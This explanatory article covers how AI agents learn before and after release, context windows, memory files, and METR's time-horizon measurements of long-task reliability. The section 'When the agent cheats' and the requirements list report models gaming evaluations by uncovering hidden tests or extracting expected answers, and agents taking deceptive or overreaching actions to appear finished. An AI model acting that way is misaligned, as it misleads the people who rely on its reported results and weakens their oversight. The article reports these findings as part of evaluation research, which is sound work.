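# Reliability over long tasks and learning after deployment in AI systems

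## How AI agents learn before and after release

An AI agent consists of a language model and the program that runs it, and it acts in repeated steps using tools. Companies use agents to write software, search records and operate computers, and one job can last hours or days. In most agents, the model does not change while it works. Its developer finished training it before release, and what the agent learns on the job goes into the text the model is working from or into notes. Researchers disagree about whether this is good enough for long tasks, and about how continued changes to the model would affect safety.

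A competent new employee hired to maintain a company's billing software for three months would be slow in the first week and much quicker by the last. How much of that improvement an AI agent could match in the same job depends on where its experience is stored.

### Training, and the freeze at release

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers inside the network that fix how it responds. Training sets them. It begins with pretraining, in which the network works through an enormous body of text and predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the quantity that pretraining tries to make small:

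$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text and $P$ is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A token adds almost nothing to this loss if the network confidently predicted it, and a lot if the network confidently predicted a different one. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Grammar and facts build up in the weights because they help with prediction, without anyone entering them by hand.

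After pretraining, a network can continue a text but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation, as Chen and colleagues note. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. For software, the grader can be a set of tests. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) had the model make sixteen attempts at a time. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

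Developers normally freeze a model's weights at release. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises customers that each Claude model name refers to one fixed set of weights and that an updated version gets a new name. The software around the model, such as safety filters, can still change and cause small differences in behaviour.

Developers have good reasons to freeze a model's weights after release. One set of weights usually serves many customers, so a lesson from one company's billing code would alter the model for everybody else. Safety tests before release apply to the version that the developer tested. Chen and colleagues also judge it prohibitively expensive to repeat pretraining whenever knowledge goes out of date. But freezing also has drawbacks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers move abilities out of the model and into the software around it,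 says that weights tie knowledge, procedure and policy tightly together in one static object, which it treats as tolerable for single questions but a real difficulty for long jobs. An engineer cannot open the weights and correct one outdated billing procedure as she could in a manual.

### What the agent learns within a session

On its first morning, the billing agent runs the software's tests, and most of them fail. After two wrong guesses, it finds that the tests need a local database server. For the rest of the session, it starts the server before each test run, although its weights have not changed.

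The change was in the text in the context window, which is everything the model can take into account at one time: its instructions, the files it has opened, the results of commands and its own earlier output. The network computes each new token from that text, so the record of two failed guesses and one success changes the probabilities of what comes next. Researchers call this in-context learning. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory, distinct from the training data, and gives its size on current Claude models as a million tokens.

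Mirtaheri and colleagues write a model's behaviour as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, the probabilities of its possible outputs given its weights $\theta$ and the context $c$. With the network's design fixed, experience can influence behaviour through $c$ or $\theta$. A fast update is a change in behaviour caused by new text in $c$, with $\theta$ unchanged. A slow update is a change to $\theta$ made by training.

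The fast kind of learning needs no training and can help on the next step, but what is learned takes up room in the context window and requires more computation whenever the model processes it. A slow update takes up no room there, but training takes time and money, and, as Mirtaheri and colleagues point out, an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

The context window is more limiting than a size of a million tokens might suggest. Accuracy and recall decline as the text grows, an effect that Anthropic calls context rot. When a session nears the limit, the system usually replaces the earlier part with a summary and continues from there, a process called compaction. The summary might omit an instruction that the head of finance gave in the first hour, such as never to issue a refund without human approval. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a paper on agents with fixed weights, cites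 measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in an agent's in-context memory and silently dropped constraints on its behaviour.

### After the session ends, and after the next model arrives

The next session starts with a new context window. Unless a person or a program has recorded what the agent learned about the database server, the agent will have to learn it again by trial and error.

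Developers mostly handle this with text files. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds, according to its documentation. People write the first, a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md. The refund rule belongs there, because Claude Code loads the project's main instruction file at the start of every session and rereads it from disk after compaction. The agent writes the second kind, called "auto memory", itself. It might record there that the tests need a database server, or that the finance team prefers small changes. Each new session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever comes first, and the agent opens the more detailed notes when it needs them. Both kinds are plain text that the company's staff can read, correct or delete.

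An agent's notes keep only part of its experience. By design, the agent does not save what it can work out from the code, which Anthropic says includes debugging fixes. A person who had traced forty faults in a billing system would have a feel for which parts tend to break together, but an agent that had done the same would have only what it wrote down. The agent is also not bound to follow its notes. Anthropic describes these files as context and "not enforced configuration", and advises keeping each instruction file under 200 lines because the model follows longer ones less well.

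In mid-November the developer releases a better model and the company switches to it. The new model's weights give it more general skill but most likely contain nothing about this company's billing software, unless the company's own sessions were included in the training data. Anthropic (2026) says that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports, and data that users have explicitly permitted for training.

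An agent's notes survive a switch to a new model because they are stored on the company's own disk, but they may not suit the new model. *Learning on the Job* cites MemCollab, a system whose developers found that giving one model's memory to another can make the second model perform worse than it would with no memory, because the notes mix knowledge of the task with the first model's habits. Claude Code now includes a check that looks for, among other things, instructions written for older models.

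If the company had trained the old model on its billing work, that training would be harder to carry over to the new one. Mirtaheri and colleagues store such training in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model's frozen ones. An adapter fits only the network it was trained with, so the company would have to use records it had kept to train another for the new model. Anthropic retires models from public use because the cost of serving them grows with their number, but it has committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released.

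### The parts that can change in use

The billing agent has more places to store a lesson than its weights and its notes. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, divides a coding agent into the model, the harness that runs it and the context that configures it, and observes that the system can learn at each of these levels. A somewhat finer division has five parts:

- Weights. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on the reactions of users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours, in which the company turns billions of tokens of use into reward signals, adjusts the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it if it passes.
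- The context window. In Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiments, an agent working on a code repository starts each task with records of its own earlier attempts at other tasks there.
- A memory bank, meaning a store outside the model that the agent writes to and reads from across sessions. Claude Code's auto memory is one.
- The scaffold program, which calls the model, passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. Many developers call this the harness; Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* describes a harness as driving a model through its execution loop. Claude Code lets users add a "hook", a command that runs at a fixed point, such as before every commit of new code, whatever the model outputs.
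- Tools. A Claude Code user can connect the agent to an outside service by adding an entry to a configuration file, mcp.json, and so give it actions that it did not have the day before.

These changes differ in reach and in how easily people can inspect them, as well as in speed. A retrained Composer goes out to users across many companies, whereas Claude Code's auto memory stays on one machine. The billing company can read a note or a hook in a minute, but it can't learn anything from reading a list of altered weights. The slow changes are only slow by comparison, as Cursor's five hours show.

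### What counts as continual learning

Continual learning, in the broad sense, is lasting change from experience during deployment, whether in a system's weights, notes or tools. The older research field of that name was narrower. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), researchers in that field assumed that learning happens in a training stage before deployment, that the results are stored in the weights, and that training adjusts the weights gradually, using data that someone supplies. All of these assumptions hold less strictly for agents.

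Hou and colleagues count a system as learning after release if what it learns persists. A model that tries twenty solutions to a billing fault and picks the best has put more effort into that fault, but the system is usually no different afterwards. If it saves a note on why nineteen of them failed, it has learned something by this definition. One borderline case is a person writing a hook after watching the agent fail, because the person has done most of the learning. Another is the context window, which would hold lessons long enough to be useful if a session ran for the whole three months.

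An agent can lose what it learned in two ways. If a session ends without saved notes, the agent loses what it learned during that session but keeps its earlier abilities. Better note-taking prevents this. Training can also overwrite an old ability while adding a new one, which note-taking does not prevent. Researchers call the severe form of this overwriting catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp decline in performance on previous tasks when a model trains on new ones.

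### Stability, plasticity and alignment

Overwriting happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose the company trains a model on one kind of work after another. After the $k$th, it wants the total expected loss over everything so far to be low:

$$\sum_{i \le k} \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim \mathcal{D}_i}\left[\mathcal{L}_i\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the data for task $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ the loss on it. But in the classical setting that Hou and colleagues describe, the earlier data are no longer available, or only in part. Training therefore lowers the newest term in the sum with little to hold the others down. Three months of billing code might improve the model's billing work and weaken its grasp of a programming language that never came up.

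A system needs plasticity, the ability to keep learning, and stability, the ability to retain what it has learned. Frozen weights are perfectly stable and not plastic at all. Researchers have many methods for getting some of both, with mixed success in experiments on forgetting. Storing information in notes involves the same tradeoff, because the context window is finite. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried one rule that favors plasticity by dropping the oldest records to make room for new ones, and another that favors stability by admitting no new records once the allowance is full.

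The abilities at risk include good conduct. Alignment training aims to make a model's behaviour fit human preferences and values, for instance by teaching it to refuse dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues explain one common method. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model to predict which response people prefer. Reinforcement learning then steers the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly, with limits on how much each update can change the language model. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

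The results go into the weights, along with the model's knowledge of grammar and databases. The billing company's refund rule can be stored in a text file, but the model's disposition to follow such a rule, or to be honest about having broken it, depends on the weights, which further training would adjust.

Two questions are in dispute. The first is whether long tasks require learning after release, and in particular whether an agent can keep a feel for the billing system in notes or must learn it through changes to its weights. The second is whether developers can make such learning safe, since a system they tested in September may have changed so much by November that the results no longer apply.

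## What reliability over a long task requires

Suppose the billing agent has a job of 100 steps, such as opening a file, changing a function and running the tests. Each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of getting through all $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$, the agent finishes 100 steps 37% of the time. With $p = 0.999$, it finishes them 90% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$:

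$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, while one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing about 693. The two agents would score almost the same on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress appear to be slowing while the length of task that models can finish is still growing fast.

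The formula treats every error as fatal, but in practice many are not. The billing agent changes a function, runs the tests, sees a failure and corrects the line. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do harm, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ is effectively $\varepsilon(1-r)$. With 90% of errors repaired, a 1% error rate is effectively 0.1%, and the 100-step job succeeds 90% of the time instead of 37%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that in transcripts of failed runs, newer models were markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating the action that had failed.

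An agent can repair an error only after noticing it, and by then a refund may already have gone to the wrong customer. If one step in 500 introduces a fault that no test covers, the success rate over 100 steps is at most 82%, however well the agent fixes its other errors.

### How METR measures time horizons

Steps are hard to count in real work, where one command might fix a typo and the next might move a database. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

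METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks METR has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR then runs the agent six times on each task, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the odds of success to the task length $t$:

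$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

A higher $\alpha$ means a more capable agent, and a higher $\beta$ means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, the task length at which $p(t)$ equals one half, is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the time the agent spends working, which is usually several times shorter than a human's. The tasks are self-contained, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the system. Every run starts from scratch, so METR's figures reflect how well an agent adapts within a task, but not whether earlier tasks make it better at later ones.

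In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. The estimates are sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to new testing software, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214.

METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable on this suite. Estimating the upper end of the curve requires long tasks that the agent fails, and the best models fail few of them. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing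 a single task could have changed the estimate to eight or 20 hours. METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had raised the horizons of recent models, lowering some by as much as 20%. Longer tasks would help, but METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more.

METR has since added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Drawing on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

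The new suite also has more open-ended tasks, on which the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, but they are significantly weaker when the work needs strategic judgment. A horizon of one working week therefore applies to work with a clear test of success. That includes a good part of the billing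 job but not, for example, deciding which of the finance team's complaints matters most.

### When the agent cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

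The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs. METR usually counts them as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). If METR excludes them, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rises to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

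A company that wants its billing software fixed would surely agree with METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure, since an agent that only reads the answers hasn't fixed the software. Cheating also makes estimates of how often an agent recovers from its errors less reliable, because tests catch 90% of those errors only if the agent passes them by doing the work.

### The half-life model

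Why should success fall with length at all, if a 16-hour task is just one eight-hour task after another? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counting in minutes that a human would need. Success then decays with length as a radioactive isotope decays with time, and the 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is the half-life:

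$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate $q$ follows from the half-life:

$$T_q = T_{50} \cdot \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
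|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | about 5 hours |
| 90% | 0.152 | about 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | about 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | about 83 seconds |

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. In METR's data, humans succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, success would halve every hour and a half, leaving only 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which looks like an arithmetic error and understates the gap.) People might be better at recovering from mistakes. But the human data combine experts of different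 ability, and Ord points out that a mix of strong and weak performers would also produce a slow decline, even if each person had a constant failure rate.

Ord's half-life model tends to predict longer 80% horizons than METR measures. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15, which is close given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of the 50% ones across models, whereas the formula gives about a third. The gap is wider for Claude Opus 4.6. Wikipedia's *METR* lists its horizons as 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, where the model predicts 3 hours 51 minutes. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon properly, since METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 14 minutes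 in the table is an extrapolation and may well be too high for recent models.

Nguyen and Fithian found another departure from a constant failure rate per minute when they fitted a more flexible version of METR's curve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI models, although a constant rate would make the 30-minute ones much harder.

### Tasks that agents always or never solve

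On the half-life model, an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its 50% horizon, so six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of such tasks. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian looked at repeated runs across all of METR's tasks and 26 models. They found that 83% of the sets of runs were unanimous, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right probability for each task.

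So a 50% horizon mostly describes a mixture of tasks, some that the agent can do and some that it can't. For the billing company, this is different from the random failures in Ord's model. If an agent fails at random half the time, it will probably succeed when someone runs it again, but if it can't do half the jobs, it will fail at the same ones next week.

The mixture also complicates a dispute about whether agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Several analysts have replaced Ord's curve with a more flexible one, the Weibull curve:

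$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. With $\kappa = 1$ the failure rate is constant, as in the half-life model, and with $\kappa < 1$ it seems to fall as the task proceeds. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton, in 2026, estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for humans. It also reports that Ord revised his view the same year and concluded that failure rates probably decline during a task.

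Zhao proved that this conclusion doesn't follow. Because tasks differ in difficulty, the same curve can arise whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It succeeds on 56% of two-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant and the same for every task, it would succeed on 31% of four-hour tasks, the square of 56%. It actually succeeds on 41%, because most of the successes at that length come from the easier half. An analyst who saw only the averages would think that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, even though its failure rate within each task is constant.

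Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, with success rate $S$, two runs of the same task would both succeed with probability $S^2$. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed with probability $S$. The actual rate at which both runs succeed shows how much the tasks differ, and Zhao used it to estimate what happens within a task. Using pairs of runs from different batches, Zhao found signs of a rising failure rate for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of five in the newer data. The evidence is not strong, because the result disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the newer tasks that METR had timed on people. The finding also depends on the assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard for the agent as a one-hour task.

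### Why the same step gets harder in a longer task

Zhao tested that assumption directly, on a task simple enough to check at every step. The model received a starting value $x_0$ and two lists of numbers, and had to compute

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

over and over. Zhao made 100 such chains and gave each to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times with 24 steps and eight times with 48. The first 24 steps were identical in both versions. The model got them all right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain stopped there and in 573 of 800 when it went on to 48. With a second open model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the chain from 48 steps to 96 cut success on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

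Most of Qwen3-8B's drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao gave the model the correct 24th value and posed the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. Restarting this way is useful for long tasks, but someone or something has to verify the intermediate value first.

A model's own mistakes can also make its later steps harder. Sinha and colleagues wanted to test how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one, so they supplied the plan and all the information it required. Each model had a dictionary that gave a number for each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B,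 had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

Its accuracy fell from turn to turn, and Sinha and colleagues suspected both the growing length of the text and the errors in it. To separate the two effects, they rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the record was fully correct, the smaller models were still somewhat less accurate than at the start because of length alone, while models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect. All of these models did worse when the record contained more errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A likely reason is that pretraining teaches a model to predict how a text continues, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another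 one.

Using larger models did not fix the problem, and neither did telling the model to check its answers. Removing earlier turns from the context helped. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Reasoning also increased how much the models could do in a single turn. Without it, even large models could not add more than six numbers in one turn with 80% accuracy, while with reasoning GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

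Nearly all leading models now reason before they act, so the plain form of self-conditioning may matter less than it did in 2025. Adding up numbers is also very different from software work, although Sinha and colleagues report the same effect in more realistic tests of agents, including one on web shopping. In software, errors can also persist outside the context window. In SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark, coding agents repeatedly extend their own earlier programs, and the code gets worse as they do. In the billing system, for example, the agent might add a discount by copying the invoice function and altering the copy, and all the tests would pass. When the tax rules changed a month later, it might update only one of the two functions. Clearing the context would not help, because the fault would be in the code that the next session opens.

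The agent does better when it does not see its past errors, but it cannot learn from errors it has no record of. The two guesses that failed on its first morning were worth keeping because they led it to the database server. A long-running agent probably needs a record of what went wrong and what to do instead, which is much more useful than a transcript of the failure.

### Random slips and systematic errors

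An agent that mistypes a customer number has made a random error and would probably get the number right on a second attempt. A systematic error happens again whenever the agent faces the same situation. For example, if billing software stores amounts in cents except in one old module that uses whole euros, an agent that assumes cents everywhere will be wrong by a factor of 100 each time it works with that module.

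Repetition is a good remedy for slips. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote among three attempts is right 97% of the time. But on the old module, all three attempts would agree on the same wrong amount. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting on their running totals, it lengthened the runs only marginally, as one would expect if the attempts shared many of their errors. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest something similar. If each attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would include at least one success 98% of the time. GPT-5 failed a third of the tasks on all six attempts.

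Outside checks can catch systematic errors if someone thought to write them. A test that covers the old module would flag the wrong amount, and the agent would correct it. But the agent would make the same mistake the next time it worked on the module, and would have to fix it again. If no test covers the module, the error goes undetected every time.

An agent that learns from its errors can avoid repeating them. Suppose the billing system contains 20 kinds of trap like the old module, and the agent meets each of them five times in three months. An agent that retains nothing makes 100 errors. An agent that learns each trap from the first encounter makes 20, most of them early on. If its lessons prevent the error in only 80% of later encounters, it makes 36. The benefit depends on how often the traps recur. If each trap came up only once, both agents would make 20 errors.

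A one-line note about euros would be enough for the old module, though perhaps not for every trap. A lack of experience also doesn't explain every systematic failure. GPT-5 may have failed some of METR's tasks because they were beyond its ability, and if so, it could learn only to avoid such tasks from a record of the failure.

### The requirements

To be reliable for three months, the billing agent would need:

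- Few errors per step. A job of 10,000 steps has even odds of success only if no more than about one step in 14,000 ends in a fatal error that nobody catches.
- Recovery. The agent needs checks that it cannot pass by cheating, and enough time to repair an error before it does harm. The company can help by holding refunds for a day before it pays them.
- Retained instructions. If each compaction of the context had a 5% chance of dropping the rule about refunds, and nothing restored it, the rule would survive 20 compactions only 36% of the time.
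- An up-to-date picture of a changing world. Colleagues alter the code and governments alter tax rates, so a note that was right in September can cause an error in November. METR's self-contained tasks hardly test this. Lee observes that in real workplaces even the goals may change while people are working on a project.
- Learning from mistakes, at least from those that will recur. The agent also has to recognise the old trap when it turns up in a new form, such as a second module that stores amounts in euros.
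- Knowing when to stop or ask. An agent that could recognise the tasks it never solves could hand them to a person. Current agents often do something worse: METR found that, when faced with hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or to appear to have finished it.

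## The view that notes, long context and new models are enough

Most of these requirements depend on carrying information from one session to the next, such as the refund rule, the old module that stores euros, or a tax rate that changed in October. Some people who build or write about AI think text can hold nearly all of this information, and that a model's weights need to change only when its developer releases a new version. HunterJay (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, gives a full account of this view in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, and calls the method prosaic because versions of it are already in use.

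The argument assumes that nobody makes a breakthrough in updating weights during use. A day's work, or even a month's, is very little data to train a model on. According to HunterJay, training on it usually causes catastrophic forgetting or allows only very small changes. Such training might bring out knowledge the model already has, but it can't reliably teach anything new. The agent's experience therefore has to be stored somewhere other than its weights.

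### What the agent leaves for its successor

Applied to the billing agent, the proposal works like this:

1. The agent does a task and keeps everything it finds along the way in its context window, perhaps a dozen novels' worth of text.
2. When it finishes, it writes a few short notes, which HunterJay calls memories. One might record that the company prefers to communicate in German, and another where to find the documentation.
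3. It also writes documentation of what it did and learned. This can be long, and it stays on disk.
4. The next session starts with all the memories in its context window and opens the documentation when it needs to.
5. When the company switches to a new model, that model inherits the memories and the documentation, and starts by improving and compressing them.

Claude Code's instruction files and auto memory already come close to this. HunterJay uses such files and finds that they work "okay", a limitation he attributes to models not yet being good at writing or using notes. To write a useful note, a model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know, which means separating what it read recently from what was already in its weights. It also has to predict how the copy will respond to the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many irrelevant facts, and Kimi K2.5, a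 Chinese open-weight model, tended to bring up its notes in unrelated conversations. HunterJay expects both problems to shrink as models become more capable, partly because compaction requires the same skill, which AI companies are already working to improve.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on the context window. On the Dwarkesh Podcast (2026), in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A person would need days or weeks to read a million words. A new engineer might take six months to understand a code base that a model can read into its window at once. Amodei said that the model's lack of familiarity with the code was not one of the main complaints he saw about Claude Code.

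Dwarkesh Patel, his interviewer, answered that programming is a special case because the code is itself a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. The billing job is only partly written down. The agent can read every function in the system, but the finance team may never have recorded why it tolerates some faults and complains about others.

Patel also doubted that context windows would grow to the 10 or 100 million tokens that might hold six months of experience. The windows had stayed at roughly the same size for two years, and people reported that models got worse when the text was very long. Amodei called longer context an engineering problem. A company has to train the model on longer texts and then find enough fast memory to store its intermediate results for every token. He thought some of the decline came from training models on short texts and then using them on long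 ones. He may be right, but this decline, known as context rot, remains a problem in current Claude models.

Amodei thought that training before release, together with in-context learning, might be enough for most of AI's economic effects. He was not arguing that changing weights is pointless, and he thought Anthropic had a good chance of also solving continual learning within a year or two.

### The 50-day budget

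Memories that stay in the context window eventually fill it. HunterJay imagines a model with a million-token window that needs half of it for the task at hand. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

HunterJay made these numbers up to show how much room there is, and considers them close to a worst case. Few people memorise 6,000 words of new information every day and retain it for life. An agent that wrote only 1,000 tokens of memories a day would have room for 500 days. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also thinks that continual learning is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". In 2025, he had GPT-5 Pro estimate the length of everything he had published in his newsletter, Interconnects. The estimate was 500,000 tokens, the same amount of space that HunterJay sets aside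 for memories.

On this account, the developer releases a better model after about 50 days. Some of the information in the notes may already be built into the new model, so it can delete those parts. It may also write more densely, or be better at looking things up when needed, so that it can move some memories to the documentation. HunterJay suggests that these improvements and a longer context window might add another 50 days, and that each later release might do the same.

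The longer window matters here. If the new model halved the notes and the window stayed the same, it would free 250,000 tokens, or 25 days. With a window of 1.5 million tokens, the plan could run indefinitely. Let $N_k$ be the number of tokens of notes just before the $k$th new model arrives, with a release every 50 days and each new model halving what it inherits:

$$N_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}N_k + 500{,}000$$

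The total starts at 500,000 and rises towards a million without passing it, which leaves half a million for the task. But after three releases, the notes from the first 50 days would be cut to an eighth of their length. The agent would lose nothing important only if the material cut was on disk, out of date or already in the new model's weights.

Current products give memories much less space. Claude Code limits its auto memory index to 25 kilobytes, or roughly 6,000 tokens of English, which is less than one day's memories in HunterJay's example. That is workable if most memories are pointers to longer files, as HunterJay suggests they could be. But the agent then has to know when to open a file. If it assumes that the old module stores amounts in cents like all the others, it has no reason to look for a file about euros. The warning would help most if it were already in the context window,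 where space is limited.

HunterJay says the plan would fail only if the job needed several books' worth of information in the context window at all times, new information of that kind arrived faster than windows grew, and later models couldn't compress it or move it to disk. The billing job probably doesn't meet these conditions, but a job that requires tracking hundreds of customers' circumstances from day to day might.

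### Training a model to write better notes

If note-taking is a skill, developers can train it before release. HunterJay sketches a way to do this with reinforcement learning. In the proposed loop, the grader does not score a model as soon as it finishes a task. The model first writes its memories and documentation. Fresh copies of the model then receive these notes and attempt further tasks, and the reward depends on how well all of them do, minus a penalty for length:

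$$R = f(r_1, \dots, r_n) - g(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n, L)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of the $i$th copy, $\ell_i$ is the length of its memories and $L$ is the size of the context window. HunterJay does not specify the functions $f$ and $g$. Training on this reward should make the model better at both writing and using notes, and after release the model applies this skill to whatever job it gets.

If the copies only repeated the original task, the model could earn its reward by writing out the solution. HunterJay would therefore draw about 89% of the later tasks from similar work, such as the other jobs one employee might do at the same company. Another 10% would be unrelated, so that models learn to ignore notes that don't apply. The remaining 1% would repeat the original task, since real jobs sometimes repeat. The percentages are a guess. With these percentages, if $f$ were a simple average,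 notes that raised success on similar tasks by two percentage points but lowered it by 20 points on unrelated ones would be slightly worse than no notes. The length penalty discourages the model from saving everything just in case. HunterJay would probably not apply it to documentation, which takes up no room until a copy opens it.

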